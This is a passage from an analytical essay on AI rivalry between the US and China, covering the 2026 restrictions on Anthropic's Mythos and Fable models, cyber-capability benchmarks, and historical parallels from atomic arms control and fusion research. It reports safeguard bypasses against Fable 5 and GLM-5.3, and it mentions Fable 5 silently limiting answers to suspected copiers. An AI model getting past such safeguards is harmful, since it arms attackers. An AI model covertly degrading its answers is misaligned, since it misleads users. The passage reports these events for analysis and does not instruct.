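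People who hold both assumptions firmly are caught in the trap, but there are ways out of it. A supporter of racing can drop the assumption that everybody is well informed and say that Washington understands superintelligence but Beijing doesn't yet. The race would then be safer only while Beijing stayed unconvinced, and American officials who argued publicly for a Manhattan Project would do a good deal to convince it. A supporter can also say that American nuclear weapons would deter China from attacking. But anyone who says this accepts that nuclear deterrence still works, and if it would also work for China against an American superintelligence, the decisive advantage disappears. The best reply is that deterrence might hold until the project succeeded and fail afterwards. This is possible, but China would have to hold back during the period when attacking would make most sense.

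Katzke and Futerman are less convincing about the remedy. They expect verification to work because a project to build superintelligence would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. Vaynman and Volpe, in the last paper of the RAND collection, argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so checking one would mean intruding on the other. Katzke and Futerman's description would fit a single desert compound, but Vaynman and Volpe's would fit a company that trained a model for paying customers and found that it could also do AI research. In the second case, inspectors would be looking for a difference in how people used the same machines, and a state that feared for its survival might not wait for their report.

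## The restriction of American AI models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model it had trained for general use could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It attributed this to the model's ability to write code and reason, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's point that civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. Over the next few months the company, and then the American government, decided who could use models of this kind. They excluded China, so its officials had to judge the models without access to them.

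### From limited release to shutdown

In its announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it generally. Over a few weeks, it had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before anyone hostile had a similar model. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations and reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical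 severity.

Some governments outside the United States also had access to Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in April and published the results. According to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026), the Canadian government gained access in early June. Around the same time, Anthropic introduced two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strict safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only chosen partners could use it.

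At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the American government. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says it had to suspend access to both new models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* explains that Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

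Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the government dropped the restrictions in less than three weeks. A July column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports more precisely that Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved partners, who had to accept much stricter terms. By 6 October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

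### Why Washington acted

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, so both explanations of the order rest on inference.

One reported reason for the restrictions is that officials had found a security flaw. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which might have given foreigners some of Mythos's abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations gives a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a method that broadly defeated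 them. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

The other explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had demanded that the company allow his department "any lawful use" of its tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign firms such as Huawei, and Trump told the rest of the government to stop using its products. Prospect thinks the administration still held a grudge in June. Business Standard says some "strong-arming" is possible.

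The strongest evidence that the quarrel motivated the order is that it applied to only one company. If the danger was what the demonstration had revealed, the government should have restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too, since Anthropic says that model could do the same things. But officials may have worried less about the demonstration than about what a better bypass would reveal. The terms of the restoration also fit the security explanation better, because a government that only wanted to hurt Anthropic had no particular reason to release the model with more safeguards and hold back the one with fewer. The quarrel might still explain why the government sent the order by letter on a Friday evening, with no warning and little evidence, when Anthropic had been testing its safeguards with the same government for weeks.

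Washington also had no settled procedure to follow. Trump had proposed an order giving the government 90 days to review new models, then scrapped it in favor of a voluntary 30-day review. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. The cause of the restriction, whether a flaw or a dispute, mattered little to a foreign government, because Washington could cut off a foreign customer's access in an afternoon either way.

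### What people in Beijing said, and who said it

Some of the Chinese reaction was public. Other accounts come from anonymous sources or from press reports that the Chinese government has not confirmed.

| When | What was said or reported | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | China needs its own Mythos as a deterrent | Zhou Hongyi, founder of a security company, in a speech |
| June | China will have an equal before the end of the year | Jie Tang, co-founder of Z.ai, on the social network X |
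| July | Regulators may limit foreign access to China's best models | Press reports |
| August | Officials fear that Mythos could be a weapon against China | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg |
| August | China should release powerful models in tiers | A social media account linked to the state broadcaster |
| September | American models increase the danger to Chinese infrastructure | Chen Yixin, minister of state security, in a signed article |

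Zhou, whose company is 360 Security Technology, told a conference in Beijing on 24 June that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon" and had sped up the discovery of flaws a hundredfold, according to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*. He thought the Americans had been astute to create Project Glasswing. Its members could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems, he said, while China was not allowed even a glimpse of it. He said a Chinese version would provide deterrence like that between nuclear states. Zhou sells cybersecurity, so he had a commercial reason to describe the danger in these terms, and he did not speak for the government.

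The evidence about Chinese officials' private views is weaker. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg story published by The Business Times, cites people who said that officials saw Mythos and similar models as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. These people also said that Beijing wanted to keep relations warm before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States on 24 September and planned no immediate action against American AI companies. The story came out while the two governments were preparing for talks, so some of the sources may have wanted Washington to hear their account.

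Chen's article is better evidence, because he signed it and runs the ministry in charge of intelligence. He wrote in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find flaws and write malicious software. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also listed six risks from AI, starting with its use to spread political rumours and incite people against the state. An official who wanted to alarm his readers about American hacking would probably have listed hacking first.

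### The allies it shut out

The June order had little direct effect on China, because Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, but it affected America's friends more. The Canadian government had gained access to Mythos less than two weeks before the order. Now it could not use the newest models, and Washington did not explain why.

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the other leaders of the Group of Seven that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with American AI companies, but people without a commercial interest made the same point. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, argued that allies would not adopt American AI if Washington could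 withdraw it without warning. He also thought the restrictions wasted the months in which defenders had better tools than attackers.

In 1947, British ministers had drawn the same lesson about atomic weapons from the McMahon Act. Britain then took more than five years to build a bomb, whereas a country that wants an alternative to American AI can download a Chinese model. Prospect expects many governments to do this. Full independence would be harder because a national model would probably run on rented cloud computers, and three American companies control about 85% of Canada's cloud computing.

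### The charge of copying

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers have caught up partly by copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese firms, including the team behind Alibaba's Qwen, of doing this with its Claude models. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on developers who had stolen intellectual property, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model that people compared to the best American ones. China's Commerce Ministry replied that it would take "all necessary measures".

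Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and The Business Times describes it as a prominent advocate of tighter limits on China, so its accusations need independent support. But the company took the threat seriously enough to risk annoying its customers. On 11 June, the day before the order, it apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to people suspected of trying to replicate the model.

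Distillation is a much weaker form of copying than what Klaus Fuchs made possible, because a developer who distils a model sees only its answers and has to build the rest. It also requires access to the model, and Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so a Chinese developer could not have distilled it in the ordinary way. Fable 5 was public for a few days in June and again from about the beginning of July, but it refused cyber requests so widely that users complained. Distilling public models could have helped Chinese firms with coding and reasoning in general. Anthropic traces Mythos's hacking skill to those abilities, so this would have brought the firms part of the way to matching it. But distillation does not explain well how a Chinese model could have fully matched Mythos at hacking, unless someone gained access to the restricted models without permission. The Council on Foreign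 Relations refers to reports that somebody did but does not connect them with China.

Keeping Chinese users away from public models has also been hard. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for unknown flaws and found several in a major security product. Anthropic said two members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

### Beijing considers restrictions of its own

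Chinese developers usually publish their models as open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the strongest of these models. The Commerce Ministry had held sessions with technology companies on whether and how to restrict exports of their best models, and officials wanted to limit who could invest in AI start-ups, according to reports cited by Business Standard. A few months earlier, legal scholars had met to outline a law that might let Beijing keep frontier models, the most capable of their time, inside the country or withhold them from the public altogether. In early August Yuyuantantian, a social media account that often signals official thinking, proposed a tiered system in which access would depend on how powerful and risky a model was.

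*China's Mythos Moment*, a July article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, described three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. It could allow a normal release, let ministries and trusted companies use the model first, or keep it inside laboratories and government. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that the second option was the most likely after a sudden jump in capability. Companies already had to submit test results to the Cyberspace Administration before a release. The required tests mostly covered political content and did not include hacking, but Sheehan expected regulators to add it.

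The first real test was GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August the company announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for vetted partners. This resembles Project Glasswing, but the wait was two weeks instead of months, and anyone could then download the model.

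Outsiders then tested the controls. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks it was given. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report getting past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. Z.ai's promise to keep sensitive functions for trusted partners was therefore weak. But outsiders could discover this within a few weeks, whereas Chinese testers had no access to Mythos and could not check what Anthropic said about it.

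If Beijing has adopted the restrictions that the July reports described, they did not prevent the release of China's most capable hacking model. Xi praised openness in a speech that month and insisted that AI stay under human control. Chen's article in September called AI an "international public good" and criticised closed systems. Beijing gains influence abroad from free Chinese models and would lose it by banning their export.

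### How far behind was China?

Testers usually measure the gap in months, by finding the older American model that scores about the same as a new Chinese one and counting the time between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, with American ones. GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier on 70 short tests of hacking skill, and one released seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be shrinking.

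AISI warned that these results could not be used to predict whether Chinese models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The next test, in July, suggested that they had not. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that had prompted Bessent's threat. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the most recent American models. On 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that took full control, while the best models averaged 20 such attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

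Some people had already announced that China had caught up. SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed in a July headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. The comparison in circulation did not include Mythos. It came from one security company's test of one kind of flaw, in which GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Anthropic's ordinary coding tool scored 32 to 37%.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai published its own figures, and others soon tested the model:

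| Test | Chinese model | American model | Who tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack | Kimi K3: step 17 | Best models: step 28.5 | AISI and CAISI |
| Finding and verifying flaws in source code (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Attack-development tasks done in six hours | GLM-5.3: 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |
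| Attempts that produced a working attack | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos: 14% | Anthropic |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set | Irregular |

The rows give different results partly because they measure different skills. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* notes that Mythos 5 was still well ahead when the task was to build an attack rather than find a flaw. Finding flaws is most of what a defender needs, so China's shortfall was mainly in offence.

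Jie Tang had promised a model equal to Mythos before the end of 2026, and whether one has appeared depends on which Mythos he meant. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3. Chance could explain the difference between the 12% and 14% in the table. If Anthropic had made 100 attempts with each model, two equally good models would often differ by that much. By this measure, a Chinese company caught up with the April model in less than five months. ChinaTalk had cited an American think tank's forecast that this would happen in February 2027.

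Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because a dangerous Chinese rival strengthens its case for limits on chips. But CAISI's estimate also supports it. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August would be April, when Mythos Preview came out. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months. Counted back from GLM-5.3's release, that gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. The three estimates therefore don't settle whether GLM-5.3 has fully matched Mythos Preview.

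No Chinese model has matched the newest American ones. By Z.ai's own account, Mythos 5 clearly beat GLM-5.3 at building attacks. GPT-6 Astra also did far better in Irregular's scenarios. In November an Israeli company, A Security, reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 had matched or beaten five commercial American models at finding planted flaws in web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the test covered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but none from Anthropic. The result suggests that the Chinese models are competitive with those American companies sell to everyone, while the restricted models remain ahead.

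Measuring the American lead from release dates also makes it look shorter than it was. Anthropic and some of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. A rival estimating the lead has to allow for whatever the company has built but not yet announced, which the rival cannot measure.

Because of this, two governments can look at the same estimates and prepare for quite different leads. Figures available in June put China three to eight months behind the United States. Suppose every value in that range is equally likely, and each side thinks the error it fears is nine times as harmful as the opposite error. Under the formula for shading an estimate, a Chinese planner, who fears a longer American lead, should prepare for 7.5 months, while an American planner, who fears a shorter one, should prepare for 3.5.

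### Which of the mechanisms appeared

Project Glasswing, a defensive programme whose members used Mythos to repair software, shows the security dilemma clearly. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder means to fix it or use it, so Zhou could fairly say that the same model could search Chinese systems for flaws. Even pure defence changes the balance when only one side can do it, because the partners' systems get safer while others stay as they were. The effect was weaker here than with most weapons because some of the repairs helped everybody. Anthropic's partners fixed flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, including Chinese ones. Z.ai has since published a list of 2,436 flaws that its own model found in 269 open-source projects. Glasswing did not provide similar help for software that only Chinese organisations use.

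There was some uncertainty about the discovery, but much less than in the atomic case. Business Standard reported rumours that Mythos had broken high-level encryption used by American intelligence, and admitted that outsiders knew very little about what these models could do. Chen, like the American analysts whom Garthoff described, wrote about capabilities and gave no evidence of intentions. Yet Chinese analysts could read AISI's test results and study each repaired flaw once the repair was public. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The string does not reveal the flaw, but anyone can check that it matches the details when the company releases them. This eases the tradeoff between transparency and security a little, because the company can show that it had found something without telling attackers what it was. The hash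 does not show who else the company has told.

From late August, Chinese analysts could also study a model close to Mythos Preview on their own machines, whereas Soviet physicists could not study an atomic bomb directly until they had built one.

It is harder to say whether Beijing disbelieved American assurances, because it received hardly any in public. In its April announcement, Anthropic said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. In July Trump said he was cautious about restricting AI companies because he did not want to come second to China. A White House spokeswoman talked of widening the gap between America and the rest of the world. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that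 American AI companies worried China because they could share customers' data with the American government or military. At the time, the American government had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and the company was suing it, but a Chinese planner could not count on the dispute lasting.

Z.ai was already selling a series of rival models before the restrictions, and it released GLM-5.2 in June, the month of Zhou's speech. Chinese companies had strong commercial reasons to build better models, and hacking skill seems to come largely with skill at coding. Exclusion gave Zhou an argument for a Chinese Mythos and may have made officials more willing to support one. There is no good evidence that it sped up the development of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced nine weeks after the June order.

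A spiral began to form around AI. When the Pentagon put Alibaba and other firms on a list of companies that it says support the Chinese military, Beijing put export controls on two American rare-earth companies. The Commerce Ministry issued its warning in response to Bessent's talk of sanctions over copying. Neither Chinese move was a response to the restriction of Mythos.

Nobody has reported an attack, or preparations for one, meant to stop the American models. Bloomberg's sources said officials were preparing responses in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, and mentioned sanctions and trade blacklists. The absence of reported attacks fits the view that an attack makes sense only against a large and lasting advantage. It is only weak evidence against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because covert sabotage would leave no public trace and neither side thought Mythos was about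 to settle the rivalry. The worst case has also mostly not happened so far. Western intelligence agencies warned in June that frontier models could change hacking within months. Reports of new flaws then reached record levels, but Martin found no matching rise in attacks by mid-September.

Chinese fear continued after America stopped being the only country with such a model. Chen's article appeared about two weeks after Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, and he still named the American models as the danger. Stalin did not feel safe after his first atomic test either. GLM-5.3 may have added to the problem, since criminals and foreign intelligence services can download it as easily as Chinese defenders can, and Z.ai cannot take it back.

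## Sharing the discovery: proposals, results and limits

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 without needing any government's agreement, which let anyone study a model close to Mythos Preview. Governments have also tried to end monopolies by agreement. They failed with the atomic bomb in 1946 and succeeded with fusion energy in the 1950s. The United States and China began to talk about AI in 2026.

### Telling Stalin first

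The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from his occupied country in 1943 and soon learned how far the American bomb project had got. In July 1944 he sent President Roosevelt a memorandum about the period after the war, warning that any advantage from the bomb would be temporary and that a race to build more would be "a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, without technical details, and to start discussing control. He cared most about timing, because the news would be an invitation if it came before anyone had a bomb but could sound like a threat afterwards.

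Bohr had already put the idea to Churchill in May, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt seemed friendlier in August. But in September the two leaders agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park to keep the project secret from the world, and asked for steps to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

Stalin's spies had been reporting on the project since 1941. The disclosure Bohr proposed would therefore have given away almost nothing, and because his allies kept silent, Stalin knew they were hiding the bomb from him. Roosevelt and Churchill may have overestimated the value of secrecy because they didn't know how much Stalin had already learned.

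The physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the University of Chicago, who had worked on plutonium, made a related argument in June 1945. They wrote that Soviet scientists understood the basic physics and could repeat the American work within a few years, however hard the Americans tried to hide it. They warned that an unannounced attack on Japan would make other countries doubt any later American promise to give up the weapon. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. A panel of senior scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's group also thought that no agreement on paper would be enough without effective controls, such as rationing uranium ore.

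Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, began to favour a direct approach to Moscow only after Hiroshima. On 11 September 1945 he advised Truman to consult the British and then negotiate with the Soviet Union directly and at once, rather than through a large international conference. He suggested that the United States could offer to stop work on bombs and lock away those it had, if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed that none of the three would use the weapon without the consent of all. Soviet distrust would grow, he warned, if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He cared less about whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it would be a willing partner by then.

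Truman's cabinet split over the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. In November Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister offered to exchange basic science, but said they would share practical information only after effective safeguards existed against its misuse. They also referred the problem to the United Nations, a step Stimson had wanted to avoid.

### An authority that would own the mines

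In March 1946 the State Department published a plan by a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The consultants first rejected the obvious scheme, in which each country would run its own atomic plants and inspectors would check that nobody was making bombs. Peaceful and military plants do the same work until nearly the last step, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product.

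The consultants proposed barring countries from the dangerous work. An international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium mining and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, while countries could still use isotopes for medicine and operate small research reactors. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not need to work out its purpose, because the plant itself would break the rules. In Jervis's terms, they were trying to create a visible distinction between offence and defence that did not exist naturally.

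A country might still seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants proposed spreading the plants among countries so that no country could gain a large lead this way. The others would probably have a year or so to respond before the seizing country had bombs. The consultants relied on this warning time for safety and said little about punishment.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch kept the Authority but thought a law without penalties was useless. He demanded swift and certain punishment for violations, and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

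Acheson and Lilienthal disliked this addition. If a great power broke the treaty, punishing it would mean war, and other countries could fight such a war however the Security Council voted. They thought the demand would gain nothing and would give Moscow an easy reason to refuse.

The demand to give up the veto looked worse from Moscow. The Security Council had eleven members in 1946, seven votes were enough to pass a resolution, and the Soviet Union could rely only on Poland to vote with it. Without the veto, a majority friendly to Washington could authorise force against the Soviet Union over atomic energy. The Authority would probably have a similar majority, and it would own mines and factories on Soviet territory. This was a good argument for keeping the veto, but Baruch could also make a good argument for removing it, because any country able to pardon itself would not really be under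 control.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed the order:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and takes control of the dangerous work | States sign a treaty that bans making, keeping or using atomic weapons |
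| Existing bombs | The United States stops production and disposes of them once controls are working | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checks | The Authority's own staff and inspectors | Each state passes laws against violations within six months |
| Punishment | No veto for violators | The veto stays |
| Risk if the other side cheats | Moscow has revealed its plants and the Americans still have bombs | Washington has given up its bombs and cannot see Soviet work |

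Neither side could accept the other's first step. Moving in small stages, the usual remedy, didn't help much, although in principle it reduces the confidence a state needs to go first. Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains 10 units from a complete agreement but loses 40 if it goes first and the other side takes the benefit and defaults. It should go first only if it thinks the other side is more than 80% likely to comply. If the deal is split into ten equal stages, it loses only 4 from a default at any stage. If a cheat would default at the first chance, the required probability falls to 4/14, or about 29%.

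Both governments talked about proceeding in stages, but the steps were hard to divide. Inspectors who mapped Soviet uranium mines would have immediately given American planners a list of targets, an example of the transparency-security tradeoff. Truman could have dismantled his bombs one at a time, but the United States would have kept its ability to build more. Nor could a government take back scientific information it had shared if a deal collapsed partway through.

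Neither government slowed its bomb work while it negotiated. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, with foreign observers present, and the Soviet project kept its top priority. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto could block it in the Security Council. In June 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspection of declared plants that countries would continue to run, which was close to the scheme that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected at the start.

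### Could any plan have succeeded?

Historians disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union ever had a real chance to agree on control of the bomb. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), treated Roosevelt's rejection of Bohr's proposal as a real choice, made because he wanted the bomb as a diplomatic advantage after the war. On his reading, the best opportunity had passed before Truman took office. Barton Bernstein, writing in 1974, blamed both governments about equally, since neither would take the risks the other required. Craig and Radchenko give more weight to the spy scandal of early 1946, after which they think Washington had little interest in a plan Moscow might accept.

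Holloway's evidence suggests that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even after a frank approach. If so, the wording of Baruch's clauses hardly mattered. Stalin could have dropped his objections about the veto and still kept a secret programme, but he had good reason to expect American inspectors to find it if they came in.

The most pessimistic view is probably right about the Baruch Plan, which asked the excluded state to open its territory and give up its own programme while the holder kept its bombs until a date it would largely decide. The case against Bohr's proposal is weaker, because telling Stalin in 1944 would not have required anyone to inspect or disarm. Even if it had failed to stop a Soviet bomb, the two governments might have had one less grievance when their quarrel began. Nobody can test what Bohr's proposal or Stimson's plan would have achieved.

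### Kurchatov at Harwell

Fusion, the joining of light atoms, powers the hydrogen bomb. From the late 1940s, scientists also hoped to control it to make electricity. The American, British and Soviet governments each kept this work secret, partly because a fusion machine would emit neutrons that could turn uranium into plutonium for bombs.

A false claim had helped to start the American fusion programme. In March 1951 President Perón, relying on the Austrian-born physicist Ronald Richter, announced that Argentina had achieved controlled fusion. After reading the news, the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer worked on the problem and designed the stellarator, a machine to hold hot gas in a magnetic field. The Atomic Energy Commission soon began funding it.

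In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, came to Britain with the Soviet leaders Khrushchev and Bulganin. At his own request he spoke at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and described Soviet fusion experiments in detail. His colleagues had passed very large electric currents through a thin gas so that the currents' own magnetic field squeezed and heated the gas. They had detected neutrons, which looked like proof that heat was causing fusion, but he explained that the neutrons came from a few particles accelerated by instabilities in the gas.

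Some of the scientists listening were secretly doing the same experiments and could not say so. They learned that the Soviet Union was about as far along as they were, and that secrecy was keeping very little from it.

They also received a warning from Kurchatov, but still made a mistaken claim. In January 1958 the British announced neutrons from ZETA, a large machine at Harwell, and the laboratory's director said he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion caused by heat. By May the laboratory had withdrawn the claim, for much the same reason Kurchatov had given. As with polywater, openness led to a quick correction but did not prevent the error.

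The American and British governments lifted most of the secrecy around fusion research just before a UN conference in Geneva in September 1958. Lewis Strauss, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission until that summer, had hoped to exhibit an American breakthrough there. The Americans shipped real machines to Geneva, and the Soviet delegation brought volumes of previously secret papers. Scientists found that the three countries had independently reached similar ideas. For example, Richard Post in California and Gersh Budker in the Soviet Union had both designed devices that trap hot gas between two strong magnetic fields. All three countries had trouble with instabilities, and none was close to building a power station.

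Ten years later the Soviet Union did appear to have a lead. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Soviet scientists reported that the T-3, a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, had held gas at around ten million degrees for much longer than other machines could. Many Western scientists doubted the temperature. The Soviets invited a British team to Moscow, and the team brought its own laser to measure the temperature without relying on Soviet instruments. In 1969 the team confirmed the result. Princeton rebuilt its largest stellarator as a tokamak within about a year.

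This case was very different from the beam weapon at Semipalatinsk, a site Americans could not visit for fifteen years. Here the excluded scientists examined the machine itself using a different method, as the 2026 protocol for extraterrestrial signals recommends. They then copied it with the holder's consent.

Cooperation later grew into ITER, a joint fusion project that Wright and colleagues gave as a model for how states might share knowledge from an alien signal. Gorbachev proposed it to Reagan at their first summit in 1985. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it. The reactor is under construction in southern France. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by making parts. All members may use the resulting knowledge. The project is far behind schedule, and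 under a plan announced in 2024, the reactor will not burn the fuel for a full fusion reaction until 2039.

### Why fusion was easier to open

The most obvious reason is that fusion research offered no weapon that states with hydrogen bombs did not already have. By the late 1950s ordinary reactors were making plenty of plutonium, so the fear that fusion machines would be needed to produce it had faded. Inspectors at a fusion laboratory would see no warheads, and a state could not win a war by cheating on an exchange of papers.

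It also mattered that no government had a monopoly. Each of the three could see from the others' results that it would give up little by sharing and get something back. In 1946, by contrast, only the United States had anything to share. Fusion was also difficult and expensive, and after 1958 scientists could truthfully tell their governments that they needed help.

Research on laser fusion provides a check on this explanation. From the 1960s, American laboratories studied how to ignite small fuel pellets with lasers, which involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. They kept important parts of that work secret until the early 1990s, while colleagues who used magnets published freely. Both groups studied the same reaction, so the difference in secrecy seems to have come from the connection with weapons.

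Governments opened some fission research on the same principle. At an earlier Geneva conference, in 1955, they released a great deal about reactors but kept bomb designs and most enrichment methods secret. The fusion case is therefore good evidence that scientists from hostile countries can work together and check each other's claims, but poor evidence that a state will share a discovery that would give it power over others, because no state in that case shared anything of that kind.

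### When more knowledge makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a reason to doubt that openness always helps. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

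A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone can see that the best team leads the next by Δ. The trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will not bother to overtake as long as

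*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore applies safety of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is greater than *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins and there is a 70% chance of disaster.

Teams that know less can behave more safely. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that cuts safety accepts a certain increase in danger for a small improvement in its odds. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model for two sets of values:

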